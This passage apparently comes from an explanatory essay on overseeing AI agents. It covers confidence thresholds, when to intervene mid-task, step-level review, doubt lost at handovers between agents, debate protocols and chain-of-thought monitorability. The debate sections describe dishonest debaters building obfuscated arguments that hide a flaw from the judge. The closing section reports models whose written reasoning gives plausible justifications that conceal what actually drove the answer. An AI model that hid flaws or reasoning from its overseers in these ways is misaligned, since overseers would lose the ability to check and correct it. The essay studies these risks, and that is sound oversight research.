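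If a reviewer can check only 20 results in every 100, and all mistakes are equally serious, the overseer should send the 20 with the lowest confidence, so only the ranking matters. A method such as *Confidence Reasoning Graphs*, which improved calibration much more than ranking, is more useful to an overseer who sets a confidence threshold by weighing the harm of a mistake against the effort of a check than to one with a fixed number of checks.

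### Risk and the value of stepping in

The threshold holds only if a check catches every error. If the reviewer catches only a share d of wrong results, the check is worth less and the threshold falls to 1 − c/(dL). If a $15 check misses half the errors, the threshold falls from 0.70 to 0.40, so the overseer should accept the train result under any of the four figures, even though the risk hasn't changed.

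How much an intervention can achieve partway through a task also depends on the agent's situation. Suppose two agents both have a 0.64 chance of success, but one is about to buy a non-refundable ticket and the other has already bought one. A check can prevent the loss only in the first case. Lin and colleagues similarly compare opening the wrong file, which is easy to undo, with emailing the wrong person, which is not. They note that a threshold on calibrated risk is optimal for a single decision under the assumptions of Chow's 1970 rule, but can be insufficient for an agent's trajectory.

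The quantity that settles the matter is the intervention advantage,

τ(h) = Q_intervene(h) − Q_continue(h),

where h is the run so far and each Q is the expected value of the outcome after that choice, with costs subtracted. Intervening is worthwhile when τ is positive. If the intervention always prevents the loss, τ is (1 − R)L − c, which gives the original threshold again. In other cases, two runs with the same R can call for different actions.

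Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Control*, measured how often this happens in ALFWorld, the simulated household. They replayed an agent's run up to a chosen point and then tried three actions from there: letting the agent continue, handing over to an expert, and quitting. A model trained to predict failure did so fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.74 and a calibration error of 0.06. But among the runs it scored above 0.7 for failure, handing over was best in 46% and quitting was best in 48%, and these two kinds of run were mixed together along the score scale.

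One study measured decisions by regret, the gap between the value of the best action and that of the chosen one. With the same inputs and the same type of model, training to predict the value of intervening instead of failure cut regret from 0.513 to 0.094. Recalibrating a confidence score with Platt scaling reduced its calibration error from 0.463 to 0.006 but left its regret at 0.318, because rescaling can't separate runs that have the same score.

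The advantage persisted on 300 new tasks with a stronger model, GPT-5.4, taking over from the agent. A controller that used failure risk handed over 48% of the tasks, and 37% succeeded. A controller trained on the results of interventions handed over 35%, and 45% succeeded. Handing over every task gave a success rate of 40%. But the overall benefit was small. Under a scoring scheme that gave 1 for success, −1 for failure and 0 for quitting, minus small deductions, the better controller scored only 0.030 more than quitting at the start.

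The gains were also much smaller on two sets of reasoning problems, where the only intervention was to have the same model check its work. Regret fell from 0.423 to 0.394 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 0.436 to 0.417 on HotpotQA, where the difference could be due to chance. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the self-check with an intervention that supplied the right answer, the gain on GSM8K rose from 0.028 to 0.127, which suggests that the weakness of the self-check had limited the gain. Their method also needs a task that can be replayed, so it is hard to apply to an agent that sends real emails.

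Intervening too often can make an agent perform worse. In *Agents' Last Doubt* (2026), a controller free to act throughout a task had an intervention rate of 93% and scored 0.071 below the unassisted agent. When a rule limited the rate to 23%, the controller scored 0.034 above the unassisted agent. Across nine decision rules, the correlation between intervention rate and performance was −0.77, although this doesn't prove that frequent intervention caused the lower performance.

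*Learning When and How to Intervene* (2026) assessed individual interventions in 50 software tasks. Of the 242 interventions by its own system, 109 were beneficial, 106 neutral and 27 harmful, and the number of solved tasks rose from 15 to 22. Another system, SWE-PRM, intervened 284 times, but only three of these interventions were beneficial. It rescued one task and caused the agent to fail six that it would otherwise have solved.

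### Showing a reviewer where to look

If an overseer can only accept the answer or check every step, a confidence of 0.64 leads to the same decision whether it was judged end to end or computed as the product of step scores. With step scores, the overseer can also check only the most doubtful step, which takes less work than checking them all.

In the train example, suppose the answer is right only if all five steps are correct. Step 4, which relies on the holiday timetable, is wrong in 56% of the cases where the answer is wrong (0.20 / 0.357). Checking whether that timetable applies might cost $4, compared with $15 for checking everything. If it applies, confidence in the chain rises to 0.80, and the overseer can accept the answer at the 0.70 threshold.

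| Action | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Accept without checking | $17.80 |
| Check everything | $15.00 |
| Check step 4, and accept if it is sound | $11.80 |

Step scores can be useful even when they don't make the overall number more accurate, provided they identify the faulty step. Liu and colleagues found that in 30 of 50 cases from one reasoning model, Phi4-Reasoning, the step with the lowest confidence was the one people had identified as wrong. A reviewer who looked only at that step would have missed the error in the other 20 cases. Judging that 60% match rate requires knowing the length of the chains, since a random guess would be right 20% of the time with five steps and 5% with 20.

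There is less evidence about whether such pointers help people. In *HoT* (2025), 63 students each judged ten answers to arithmetic or reading questions, and they were faster when the model had highlighted the facts in its answer that came from the question. But these highlights show where a fact came from, not how doubtful a step is. The paper also cites earlier work in which good highlights saved people time and effort, while poor ones made their judgments less accurate. A confidence score that points to the wrong step could do similar harm by drawing attention away from the real error.

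An overseer could save more review time when the reasoning is longer. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) presents a tool that marks suspected errors in red and lets the reader jump to them. The paper's test data contained 2,030 sentences of model reasoning, with dozens in each sample, and 1,171 of the sentences made checkable claims. Few reviewers would check all of that with equal care. The data included errors that the model later corrected, and a reviewer who cares only about the answer would waste time on those.

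### Doubt lost at handovers

Agent systems often divide work among several components, and one component may pass on its result without its confidence. Suppose the model in the train example gives only "16:15" to a second agent, which books a taxi and is 98% sure that it made the booking correctly. If the second agent reports 0.98 for the whole task, it leaves out the doubt about the arrival time. Multiplying 0.98 by the model's confidence in the arrival time gives 0.63.

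Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*, call this effect confidence laundering. In their example, an agent chooses among three search queries, giving them probabilities of either 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02 or 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30. In both cases it sends the first query, so the search tool receives the same text. The next component can reassess the query, but no calculation based on the query alone can show whether the choice was confident or a near tie.

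One study tested what a handover needs to include, using a small Qwen model that answered HotpotQA questions using web search. For each question, the study sampled 20 answers and grouped them by meaning. A question counted as uncertain if its answers were spread over many groups. The study then measured how well a second component could identify the uncertain questions from different kinds of handover.

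| What the second component received | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Answer only | 0.618 |
| Answer and a numerical uncertainty score | 0.667 |
| Answer and a written description of the uncertainty | 0.785 |
| Answer and data from the first model's internal state | 0.874 |

The number added little, partly because the score was weak. A single number could have worked well here, since the labels came from the spread of the 20 answers, and passing on that spread as a number would have identified the uncertain questions perfectly. The test also used only one small model, and it measured whether the second component could recover the first one's uncertainty, not whether it then made better decisions.

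People can't directly read data from a model's internal state, and using it requires access to that state and a second component that can process it. For most overseers, it is more practical to pass on the combined confidence with a note identifying the most doubtful step. They should also state what the number is the probability of, so that the next component doesn't count the same doubt twice.

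### Flaws that no single step reveals

A long argument can be wrong even when every step looks almost certain. Barnes and Christiano described this problem in *Debate update* (2020) after experiments with debate, a method in which two sides argue for different answers before a judge. The debaters break their claims into smaller ones until the judge can assess a single claim directly. Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater could often build what they call an obfuscated argument, which both sides knew was wrong although neither could say where the error was.

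Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a very large number that is the product of two primes. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, but finding its factors is extremely hard. Suppose someone argues that it is prime by dividing the candidates for its smaller factor into 100 ranges and claiming that each range contains no factor. Exactly one of the 100 claims is false, and nobody knows which.

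If exactly one of an argument's 100 claims is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one, a calibrated marginal confidence for each claim is 0.99. The combining rules then give very different results, even though the argument is certainly unsound.

| Rule | Confidence in the whole argument |
|---|---|
| Minimum or average | 0.99 |
| Product of marginal confidences | 0.37 |
| Lower Fréchet bound (sum of doubts) | 0 |
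| Product of conditional confidences | 0 |

The sum of doubts is exactly right here because at most one of the claims can be false. The conditional confidences also work. They fall from 0.99 for the first claim to 0.50 for the 99th and 0 for the last, because if the first 99 ranges contain no factor, the last one must. But a verifier can give those confidences only if it has established some other way that the number isn't prime. An end-to-end judge who ran the quick test would reject the argument without checking any of the ranges.

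Spot checks help little because checking ten of the claims at random finds the false one only 10% of the time. Rejecting every long argument with small doubts would also exclude many good ones. In the experiments on physics questions, honest arguments could be long and fragile too, and the judge often needed at least 99% confidence in individual claims to favour the honest side. Barnes and Christiano concluded that an argument can be trusted if it is small enough for someone to find a single flaw, or robust enough to be wrong only if it has many flaws.

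*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes different rules. A prover breaks a claim into subclaims, and an estimator gives a probability for each one without having to find the flaw. The prover then picks one subclaim and says whether its probability is too high, too low or about right. The process repeats on that subclaim until a human judges the final one. The prover receives a reward proportional to the estimator's error, but only if it gets the direction right.

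Suppose one of ten subclaims is false and neither the prover nor the estimator knows which. The estimator gives each a 0.10 chance of being false. Whichever subclaim the prover picks is probably true, so the estimate is off by only 0.10. If the prover hides the flaw in the same way at the next level, the error falls to 0.01. A dishonest prover therefore gains very little from an argument whose flaw neither side can locate.

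Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can match a dishonest prover on average without using vastly more computation. But the computation grows in proportion to 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims at each level. This factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten, so each level can have only a few.

An honest prover can be sure of winning only if it knows the answers to its subclaims and its argument is stable. An argument has stability ρ if changing each subclaim's answer with probability at most ε changes the conclusion with probability at most ρε. A lower ρ means a more stable argument. If two thirds of studies find that a drug works, the conclusion that most studies favour the drug has ρ = 4, because a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn it.

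A chain of n steps that must all hold does badly on this measure, because adding up the doubts gives ρ = n. The five-step train example has ρ = 5, and the argument about RSA-2048 has ρ = 100. Redundancy lowers ρ. In Adams and Levine's telephone survey, ρ is 629 for the claim that exactly 629 people are Democrats but only about 21 for the claim that at least 600 are.

The first version of the proof contained an error because it defined stability using conditional probabilities of the subclaims. The corrected version, from July 2026, uses marginal probabilities. The protocol still rejects correct arguments if the prover can't find a stable way to present them, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the protocol can't distinguish such arguments from false ones. The theorems describe what debaters could do and don't establish that training real models would produce such debaters.

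### Reasoning that isn't written down

Step scores cover only the steps that a model writes. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) concludes, from measures it calls imperfect, that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more intelligent. Written reasoning is therefore likely to become a less complete record of how they reach their answers. It can also mislead when it looks complete. Lin and colleagues cite experiments in which something that a model never mentioned influenced its answer, while its written reasoning gave a plausible justification.

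This matters less if the overseer only wants to know whether an answer is right. If all five steps in the train example are sound, the train arrives at 16:15 even if the model first guessed the time and wrote the steps afterwards. But an error in the written steps is weaker evidence that the answer is wrong if the model reached it by another method. If that method is right 90% of the time when the written steps are unsound, the chance of a right answer is 0.64 + 0.36 × 0.90 = 0.96.

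An overseer can't learn why an agent acted from the combined confidence, whichever rule produced it. Five sound steps may justify buying a ticket without being the agent's reasons for buying it. How often a model recovers from a wrong step can also change between models as more of the reasoning goes unwritten. An overseer should therefore compare a new model's chain confidences with its actual results before applying a threshold that worked for the old one.
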